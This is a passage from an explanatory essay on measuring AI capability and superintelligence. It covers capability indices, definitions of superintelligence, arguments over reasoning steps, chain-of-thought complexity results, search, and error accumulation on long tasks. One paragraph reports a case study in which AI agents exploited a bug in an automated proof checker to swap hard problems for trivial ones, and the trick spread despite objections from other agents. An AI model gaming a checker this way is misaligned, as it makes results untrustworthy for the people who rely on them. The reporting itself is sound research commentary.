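Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one that required interpreting images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted. A related analysis found a second dimension in the scores, a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics that its author named "Claudiness".

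Choosing the benchmarks also brings back the problem of weights. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Estimating a scale from data therefore removes some arbitrary choices, but not all of them.

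Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 160, so it is good at mathematics for its overall level. This doesn't mean that it has more mathematical ability than programming ability in absolute terms.

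People are harder to place on the index than models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty can be right for both. The paper therefore tries four skill axes instead of one, and calls putting people and AI on a single axis "arguably quite objectionable". The ordinary index can show that one model is far ahead of another, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a system is far ahead of people.

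### Separate scales for separate demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) start instead with what each question demands of whoever answers it. Written rubrics describe levels of demand for different abilities and kinds of knowledge, and a language model uses them to rate each question on every scale. This produced 16,108 ratings per scale, and people then independently checked the quality of the ratings.

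*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that the ratings give each question a profile of what a fully competent solver would need. For example, an algebra problem in a long story might demand a lot of reading but only a little mathematics. If a model fails such problems but solves the same algebra when it is stated briefly, its weakness is probably reading. Testers can compare a system's successes and failures with the demands on each scale to predict how it will do on a new question. They can also find that a benchmark presented as a test of reasoning mostly demands knowledge.

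The rubrics define the scales independently of which models take the test, so a rating for how much mathematics a question requires should stay the same when a stronger model comes out. A model's ECI score, by contrast, can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new models and benchmarks, even if nobody has retested it.

Separate scales fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view of intelligence better than a single index does, and they let researchers check whether one system dominates another. But someone still has to decide which scales to include. Even if the rubrics put questions in the right order, researchers would have to show that the steps between levels are equal before they could say that one gap is twice as large as another.

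The upper levels are the hardest part of measuring superintelligence this way. Human experts can check whether a rubric correctly describes problems that people find easy, difficult or barely possible. But they have no experience to check it against for problems beyond anything people can solve, and a language model's ratings of those problems are hard to verify. Such a scale could show fairly reliably that a system had passed the best people in a domain, but it would show much less reliably by how much.

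## Deciding whether superintelligence is more reasoning steps

A scale that reaches superintelligence needs a quantity that can keep growing beyond the best human performance. An obvious candidate is the number of reasoning steps, where a step is one unit of sequential thought or computation, such as a line of algebra or a token in a model's chain of thought. The number of steps has a true zero, so if a superintelligence were only a mind that took more of them, "a thousand times as intelligent" might mean something. Whether superintelligence is only more steps depends partly on how one defines it.

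### From the cleverest person to a whole research field

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He compared the machine with individual people. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he expected such a machine to design better machines, which would design better ones in turn. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

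The now usual definition of superintelligence, far beyond humans in virtually all cognitive domains, closely follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom described three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general domains.
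- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

A speed superintelligence takes more steps by definition. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence takes many steps at once. A count of steps might miss quality superintelligence. Bostrom illustrated this form with the gap between people and animals such as chimpanzees. Few people believe that a chimpanzee would discover algebra just by thinking faster. He also argued that any one of the three forms could eventually create the other two.

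*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and must do so on virtually all tasks of human interest. It should also finish much sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten. A system that matched human experts at everything but did not surpass them would fall between the two, though Genewein and colleagues concede it would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

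The imagined experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without a limit like this, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system ASI if adding a large group of people to it made practically no difference to its performance. They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition partly because its name is misleading, since people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

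Their standard is partly a quantity of work. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years, and 300,000 copies of an expert-level AI running at human speed would put in the same amount in one year. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they might meet the standard without any of them being smarter than a person. Genewein and colleagues accept this possibility. They count a collective of millions of instances as one system, and find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would be ASI.

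### The step-count argument

Some people go further and argue from the theory of computation that every superintelligence, including Bostrom's quality form, could only be a matter of more reasoning steps. In 1936 Alan Turing analysed how a clerk calculates with pencil and paper, and he reduced the work to a few simple operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one and moving to the next square. He showed that one machine limited to such operations can imitate any other such machine, given the right instructions. In 1952 no computer could run the chess program he had written, so he played a game by carrying out its instructions himself, which took about half an hour per move.

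The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever a superintelligence does when it reasons is a computation.
2. Every computation is a sequence of simple steps.
3. A person with enough paper and time can carry out each of these steps.
4. Therefore, a person with enough paper and time can carry out any reasoning that a superintelligence can.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence differs from a person only in how many steps it takes and how fast it takes them.

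The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of this kind of argument. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, he argues that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up for the shortfall with computers, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper. According to the show notes of the Christian Transhumanist Association's *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, he concludes that there is no categorical difference between people and any future AI, no matter how intelligent. His claim is stronger than the numbered argument because it covers what people can understand and explain as well as what they can calculate.

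The claim that a machine's reasoning is computation is fairly safe, since a digital computer does nothing else. How much follows from "enough paper and time" is doubtful.

### A lifetime and a notebook are finite

A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to work out that token by hand. The parameters, written out at 1,000 to a page, would fill 100 million pages.

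*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, makes the general objection that minds can be equal with unlimited resources but very unequal without them. Some explanations may therefore be out of reach for a slower mind. Hassabis's claim about general learners ran into the same problem. Deutsch replies to the objection that people could augment themselves with more memory and computing power. According to the blog post, this changes the subject, because a radically augmented person might be a different kind of intelligence.

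The reply also fails for a simpler reason, which is that the computer would then be taking most of the steps. 

If the computer can be arbitrarily powerful, the comparison is between a superintelligence and a person who owns a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues ruled this out by restricting their experts to the technology of 2010.

A defender can more plausibly reply that a superintelligence would be finite too. The speed of light limits how fast information can travel through it, erasing information takes energy, and it would have to wait for experiments on living things to run. Two finite minds would then differ only in degree. This is true, but a difference in degree can determine whether anyone ever solves a problem.

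### Better concepts shorten the path

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one by one takes 999,999 additions. Someone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs one addition, one multiplication and one division. If intelligence were the number of steps taken, the person who added the numbers one by one would be the more intelligent.

Defenders answer that finding a formula is itself a computation, so a slower mind can find it too, given time. Once somebody has found a concept, others can learn it with much less effort. Students learn in a year the calculus that took Newton and Leibniz many years to develop. But calculus, like Hassabis's examples of chess and aircraft, is something people were able to learn, so it can't show that they could learn every useful concept.

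The reply also leaves out the work of finding the instructions. Anyone who wants to carry out a superintelligence's reasoning by hand first needs its program. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has turned up so far. A clerk following written instructions makes neither decision, because whoever wrote the instructions has already settled how to choose the next step and when to stop. If the clerk had to find the program by trial and error, there would be about 10^30 candidates even for a program only 100 bits long, about the length of a 12-letter word.

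Experience can shorten the search for a solution. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), the greatest possible speed-up from past data depends on how much structure the data share with the new problem. In the simplest kind of search, each bit of the program that the solver already knows halves the number of candidates, so knowing 20 bits shortens the search about a millionfold. Two minds that work at the same speed can therefore take very different amounts of time to solve the same problem.

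More reasoning steps are also little use to someone who is considering the wrong possibilities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) connects intelligence with specifying a realistic state space, the list of ways the world might be, rather than equating it with computing capacity. An investor whose list leaves out a pandemic can calculate the best portfolio for that list without error and still lose everything when a pandemic happens. As the paper notes, this definition only moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic".

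Genewein and colleagues discuss a related hypothesis, the "abstraction barrier", which their co-author Alexander Lerchner formulated. Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words, so they might combine those concepts superbly without being able to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model would reason its way to general relativity if its training text contained only the science known before Newton. But no person living before Newton could have done so either. The theory took generations of people, with new instruments and experiments, so a fair comparison would have to give the model those as well. Hassabis has suggested a better-matched test, whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no.

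### A step has no fixed size

Suppose 1,024 players enter a knockout tournament. Finding the winner takes 1,023 matches, but only ten rounds if there are enough courts. The number of steps therefore depends on whether a step is a match or a round.

The same choice arises with AI models. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares models that write out tokens with models that repeatedly feed their internal numbers back into themselves, a method called latent thought. A chain of thought works through a calculation one operation at a time, like playing a tournament match by match. A latent-thought model, if it is large enough, can do all the operations at one level simultaneously, like playing all the matches in a round at once.

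Xu and Sato defend comparing looped models with models that write tokens by number of steps, even though one pass of a looped model can involve much more arithmetic than one token. A model writing tokens reuses stored results, but fetching them leaves much of the hardware idle. A looped model recalculates everything but uses the hardware more fully, so the waiting time per step is similar. Counting steps therefore suits someone who cares about waiting time, but someone paying for electricity might choose another unit. A loop also isn't always the more powerful kind of step, because a model that picks its tokens partly at random can estimate quantities by sampling, such as the number of ways to colour a map, in some cases where a looped model without randomness can't.

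A defender of the step-count argument can choose one operation of a Turing machine as the standard unit. Ordinary computers can simulate one another with a slowdown that grows no faster than some fixed power of the running time. This bound is precise enough for sorting problems into broad classes of difficulty, but not for saying that one mind takes a thousand times as many steps as another, because a task that takes a million steps on one machine might take a trillion on a different one.

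### Following every step without grasping the whole

One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's argument gives the Ackermann function as an example. Its values grow so fast that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. He says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably calculate A(5, 5), but that doing so would have little to do with understanding the result. He adds that people can understand some things without calculating them, if they can fit them into a picture of the world.

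A defender in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies that Deutsch's statements are not about the ability to carry out any computation. This is a fair reading, but it weakens his case, because the theory of computation then supports his claim about understanding much less. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without knowing what any of them mean. A person could likewise carry out a superintelligence's program by hand without understanding its reasoning.

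Defenders can also argue that nobody understands a complicated thing all at once. Engineers understand an airliner in layers, and each team relies on summaries of the other teams' work. People might understand a superintelligence's reasoning in the same way, if it divided into parts with short summaries. But some reasoning doesn't obviously divide like this. The 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations, and many mathematicians who accepted the theorem complained that they couldn't see from the proof why it was true.

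This objection is a serious problem for Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything a superintelligence can. It does not affect the weaker claim that people could get the same answers, because the clerk's answers would be correct whether or not he understood them.

### When more steps make a problem solvable

Even if a superintelligence only took more steps of a familiar kind, the difference could be enormous. Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of the input, gives exact examples.

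Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a vast number of calculations at once, but the layers run one after another. A transformer with 100 layers therefore chooses each token in about 100 sequential steps, however long the prompt is.

One can picture this as a crowd working in rounds. In each round, each person takes any number of earlier results and combines them with a single AND, OR, NOT or majority vote. The crowd may grow with the input length n, but only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power such as n² or n³. The class TC0 contains the problems that such a crowd can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. Multiplying two long numbers is one of them. Without majority votes, the crowd can solve only a smaller class of problems, AC0, which excludes even checking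 whether a long string of bits has an odd number of 1s.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, each covering a different coin, and someone reads out a long list of rearrangements. A person can keep track by noting the order of the coins after each one. A crowd can work faster by merging neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, until one remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 rearrangements and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, and complexity theorists conjecture that no method can keep it fixed. If they are right, a transformer that answers immediately would fail on sufficiently long lists.

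Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, worked out how much a chain of thought adds. The answer depends on how its length grows with the input:

| Growth in intermediate steps | Rough number for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
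|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Linear | 1,000 | Tracking the cups, and any other task that needs one pass with a fixed number of possible states |
| Quadratic | 1 million | Also whether a route exists between two places on a map of one-way streets |
| Polynomial | 1 billion, if the number grows as n³ | Every problem in P |

Ten steps add so little because a chain of thought records only one token per step. The crowd tracking 1,000 rearrangements has to record 500 results in its first round alone. Xu and Sato find that a looped model gains much more from a logarithmic number of passes because it can update its whole internal state on each pass.

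Merrill and Sabharwal show that a logarithmic number of steps can't take a transformer beyond L, the class of problems solvable with very little working memory, roughly enough for a few counters and bookmarks. They could not identify any concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. Li and colleagues find that transformers that store each number with fixed precision remain within AC0 when given logarithmically many steps.

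With a linear number of steps, the model can write down the order of the coins after each rearrangement, and each entry is short because there are only 120 possible orders. With polynomially many steps, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In their construction, each intermediate step imitates one operation of a Turing machine, and the model uses its earlier steps to recover what the machine wrote. Li and colleagues reach a slightly larger class, P/poly, because they allow a different model for each input length.

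Several of these limits depend on unproved conjectures. The claim that an immediate answer can't track the cups depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, the class of problems solvable in a logarithmic number of rounds when each person reads only two earlier results. The claim that logarithmically many steps can't solve the one-way street problem depends on L being smaller than NL, which allows the same small memory but lets the machine guess which street to take. The claim that so few steps can't solve the hardest problems in P depends on L being smaller than P. Most complexity theorists believe all of these conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast the work must grow for certain hard search problems. Refuting it would not by itself disprove any of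 the conjectures above.

These results concern what a transformer could do with the right parameters, which training may not find. Li and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, needed very few layers. The other three, repeated squaring, evaluating circuits and combining rearrangements, probably can't be sped up much by working in parallel. Without a chain of thought, the models needed a great many layers for these three tasks or failed altogether. When they used a chain of thought, they needed only a small number of layers.

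The results support both sides of the argument about steps. Repeating the same operation more often lets a system solve problems it couldn't otherwise, so "only more steps" can make a very large difference. But the transformer that can solve everything in P does so by imitating the simple machine that Turing based on a clerk, and a person with paper can imitate that machine too. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would probably be infeasible.

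### What an extra step of search costs

Many hard problems require choosing a sequence of actions without knowing which will work. If there are ten options at each step, there are 100 possible paths of two steps, 1,000 of three and a trillion of 12. A computer that can examine a trillion paths can therefore search 12 steps deep, and one with ten times the computing power can search 13.

Better judgement can extend the search much further. If the searcher can rule out five of the ten options at every step, the same trillion paths reach a depth of about 17 steps, since 5^17 is about 0.76 trillion. Reaching that depth with all ten options would take 100,000 times the computing power.

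| Options left at each step | Depth reached with a trillion paths | Extra depth from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 | 17 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 40 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 on average | 152 | 12.6 |

Chess programs use both methods. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines a trillion sequences can search just under eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move once the program finds a reply that refutes it. At best, this nearly doubles the search depth without changing the program's choice of move. Programs also use learned estimates of which positions are promising, which let them ignore most of the remaining moves.

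This is the main reason Genewein and colleagues think scaling is enough in theory but can require a prohibitive amount of computing power in practice. If learning is a search through hypotheses and planning is a search through possible futures, more computing power allows more search and should produce more intelligence. Some algorithms that approximate Hutter's ideal agent AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. But the simple versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily, as in the first row of the table.

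Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. An unguided search with ten options per step could then look 22 steps ahead instead of 12. The same growth would allow ten billion copies of a system to run for every one that runs today, more than the number of people on Earth. A decade of growth would therefore help much more with tasks that copies can divide among themselves than with a single deep search.

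Judgement can also rule out the right answer. Suppose that each time a searcher discards half of the options, there is a 5% chance of discarding the only one that leads to a solution. Over 17 steps, the solution survives only 42% of the time, and searching the remaining options more thoroughly won't recover it. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about the built-in assumptions that make AI systems efficient. These assumptions help at first, but they can later limit what the system can find, and it then needs a new idea rather than more computing power. They also say that current models gain only a limited amount from thinking longer before their performance levels off.

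Adding copies also has limits. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster than one copy working alone. Faster thinking can speed up sequential reasoning, but it doesn't make a cell culture grow faster.

The trillion-path search is a worst case, however, because the searcher learns nothing until the end of a path. A lock with 12 dials of ten digits each has a trillion combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a locksmith who can hear the clicks needs at most 120 tries. One who can't hear them may need billions of times as many. The first locksmith does nothing the second couldn't do, as the step-count argument holds. But you can't judge a mind's intelligence well from the number of steps it can take unless you also know how many it needs.

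### Search with a checker

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, propose a training method meant to let a model check its reasoning along the way instead of only at the end. They argue that existing methods for learning from chains of thought often fail on complex problems, partly because the models don't learn to search and partly because the computation needed to produce an answer can grow exponentially. Their "Diligent Learner" follows one line of reasoning, uses a validator to check it, and goes back to try another when it fails.

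The important quantity is γ, the probability that the model proposes a good next step. Suppose γ is 0.1 and a problem needs 12 steps. If the model can check only its final answer, it succeeds on average once in a trillion attempts. If a checker can immediately reject every bad step, the model needs on average ten tries per step, or 120 in total. In this favourable case, doubling the number of steps only doubles the expected number of tries.

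That calculation holds only if γ stays the same as the reasoning gets longer. If γ started at one half and halved at every step, the expected number of tries would again grow exponentially, even with a perfect checker: 8,190 for 12 steps, about two million for 20 and about two trillion for 40.

*Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures γ on a task designed to get harder with each step. A model had to reconstruct a logical circuit, which it could do reliably only by combining all the information it had received. For small models, γ fell faster than linearly with depth. The decline was smaller but still present in frontier models. This is evidence that, at least on this kind of task, the main assumption behind the search-based route to superintelligence fails for weaker models and remains uncertain for stronger ones.

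The route also depends on having a good way to check answers. Mathematics has an unusually good one, because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs formalised in Lean, as an example of what AI systems can now produce at great expense. A new theory of ageing or a plan for tax reform can't be checked in a comparable way, and testing either could take years.

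A flawed checker can also mislead the search. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop it. More computing power would not have fixed the checker, and it would have given the agents more chances to find the bug.

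## Measuring how many steps a system can carry through

Reliable checking matters because one undetected mistake early in a long task can ruin everything after it. It is therefore natural to measure how many steps a system can complete without a fatal mistake, and that number has no obvious upper limit.

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and nobody corrects them. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. In general, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p).

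| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a system's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% on a benchmark of single steps adds less than one point to its score, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete.

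Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. To double the length of task it completes half the time from 64 steps to 128, a model only has to improve from 98.9% to 99.5% accuracy per step. LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula is compatible with both views, because any fixed error rate makes failure almost certain in a long enough task, but that length can keep growing as the error rate falls.

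Real systems follow the formula only approximately. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 runs to measure how nine models' success rates fell as tasks got longer. In 28 of 36 model-task combinations, the best-fitting curve lost a constant share of the remaining successes at each step. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern. Strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed, which a test using only shorter tasks would not reveal.

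### Adding up numbers from a list

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest of the seven models got the first addition right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the model must have become less accurate during the runs.

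One possible cause was the growing length of the text the model had to read. Another was that the model's own earlier mistakes in that text led it to make more. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to vary the share of earlier answers that were wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It breaks the assumption of independence, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

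Models trained to write a chain of thought before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models of this type were as accurate when all the earlier answers in the history were wrong as when they were all correct. They may have learned to produce a right answer instead of a likely continuation, or they may have worked out each turn afresh. Removing old turns from the history helped the other models, which suggests that changing the harness can fix part of the problem.

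Sinha and colleagues then put many words into a single turn and looked for the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest openly available models, could manage no more than six words. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per addition would be 99.99% and Claude's 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would explain why GPT-5's list was five times as long.

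These figures can include steps that don't have to happen one after another, since a system can add numbers in pairs and then add the results. Sinha and colleagues also note that their measure gives no credit to a model that makes a mistake and corrects it, though correcting mistakes matters in most real work.

### The puzzle experiments and the objections to them

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from failures on long tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum.

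"The Illusion of Thinking" compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without a long chain of thought on puzzles of varying difficulty. On easy puzzles, the versions without a long chain of thought did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the chain of thought helped. On hard puzzles, both versions scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models began to fail almost completely, their chains of thought became shorter, although most were far below the token limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not change the difficulty at which this failure began.

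Critics objected that the models might have run out of tokens, since a solution with thousands of moves takes a lot of text. Shojaee and colleagues reply that collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take roughly 100 to 200 moves, well within the token limit. With ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, the models typically made their first mistake within the first 100. Shojaee and colleagues have nevertheless removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

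This reply deals with the token limit, but it is also consistent with ordinary error accumulation. A model that got 99% of moves right would solve 53% of six-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk, 8% of eight-disk and 0.6% of nine-disk puzzles. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. The same error rate per move would give a success rate of about 3% at nine disks, and at that rate 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time.

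Shojaee and colleagues answer a related objection, that the models fail because they pick tokens partly at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness, and it still collapsed, one disk earlier. This is good evidence that random choice isn't the main cause. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, so the result isn't evidence against accumulating errors.

Other results are harder to explain with a steady error rate. On the ten-disk tower, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves, but on the 12-disk tower it made a mistake before the 50th move. It nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web and so were rare in the model's training data. If so, the number of steps is a poor guide to how difficult different types of puzzle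 are, even for a single model.

The river crossings caused a further dispute. For larger groups, the study used a boat that holds three, but under the puzzle's rules that boat cannot get six or more pairs of people across. Shojaee and colleagues now use only smaller groups, and point out that the models already failed with three pairs.

Critics also asked why the researchers did not let the models write a short program to solve the puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning rather than get answers, like a teacher who asks students to integrate by hand. That is reasonable for their purpose, but someone who wants to know what an AI system can do at work would normally let it write the program.

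The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning". Sinha and colleagues think the models had the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out, because the models first followed it correctly for many moves. Shojaee and colleagues count reliably following a method as part of reasoning, so they consider the same mistakes failures to reason.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, wanted a test where running out of tokens was a less likely explanation for failure. They asked models to find a route through a network of one-way links, a task that takes work only in proportion to the network's size. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how many links ahead a solver must explore before it knows which way to go first. On an existing benchmark of such problems, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but the average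 lookahead was below two. The team's own 2,220 problems go up to a lookahead of 800, and some restate the network as a chain of "if someone is A, then they are B" facts with invented words.

Accuracy fell abruptly once these problems were complex enough. It fell with depth even when each point had only one onward link and no search was needed. Rameshkumar and colleagues also examined real knowledge databases and mathematical proofs, and found that most examples were within the range the models could handle, but a long tail was beyond it. A model can therefore be useful on most problems people have and still fail on the deepest ones.

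The exact points of collapse are out of date, because these models are from 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed on Apple's puzzles, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released later the same year, had the same chance on tasks that take people nearly five hours. This suggests that newer models can keep going for longer before they fail, though it doesn't show that they have no point of collapse.

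### A million moves without an error

A system can also complete more steps without a better model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write long chains of thought, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

The harness called the model separately for every move. Each call contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. The harness repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It discarded badly formatted replies and any longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in them.

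If the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves and votes only once per move, its chance of finishing the puzzle is less than one in 10^455. If a move instead needs a lead of three votes, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the system finishes the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. A lead of four would be enough for a thousand times as many moves. Because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

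This calculation assumes that errors in the votes are independent. If the model made the same mistake every time, more votes would not correct it. Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. In the full run, most moves needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

Voting also has to happen after every small step. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 1,000 moves correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a majority vote on whole sequences would almost never produce the right one. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on complete answers helped only slightly.

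Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and they say they were testing execution, not insight. Each move also has a short correct answer that a program can compare across votes. Nobody can divide a research project into a million steps like that in advance. The experiment is strong evidence that when a task can be divided this way, a high error rate need not limit how many steps a system can complete. It also means that this number depends on both the model and the harness.

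### Longer reasoning and harder problems

If a system wrote more reasoning for harder problems, the length of its chain of thought might measure how much thinking it had done. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* using mazes, because the number of operations a standard search algorithm needs exactly measures a maze's difficulty. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes and the algorithm's written record of solving each one.

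The transformer solved 80% of new mazes of the same type, and its chains of thought were roughly as long as the algorithm's. Palod and colleagues then gave it 100 grids with no walls, and it solved five. On some of the easiest grids, it wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without finding a route. On mazes built by other methods, the length of its reasoning had little or no connection with their difficulty. Palod and colleagues conclude that length mostly reflects how similar a problem is to the training examples.

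The transformer had learned to copy one algorithm's records, whereas developers train commercial models partly by rewarding correct answers, so the result may not fully apply to them. But something similar happens in larger models. The models in the Apple study wrote less as the puzzles became too hard for them. A long chain of thought can also be a sign of confusion. In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, gpt-4.1-mini was wrong about one time in ten when its replies ran past roughly 700 tokens, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter replies.

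Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen 10,000 problems of one kind may solve the next from familiarity, while a model that has seen only three may have to reason it out. Both give the same answer, but they may need very different numbers of steps.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, not by how many steps the machine takes. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times people doing the tasks, although it relies on estimates for some. The original suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and the 2026 version has 228.

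AI agents, meaning models with a harness that lets them act, then attempt each task, usually several times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

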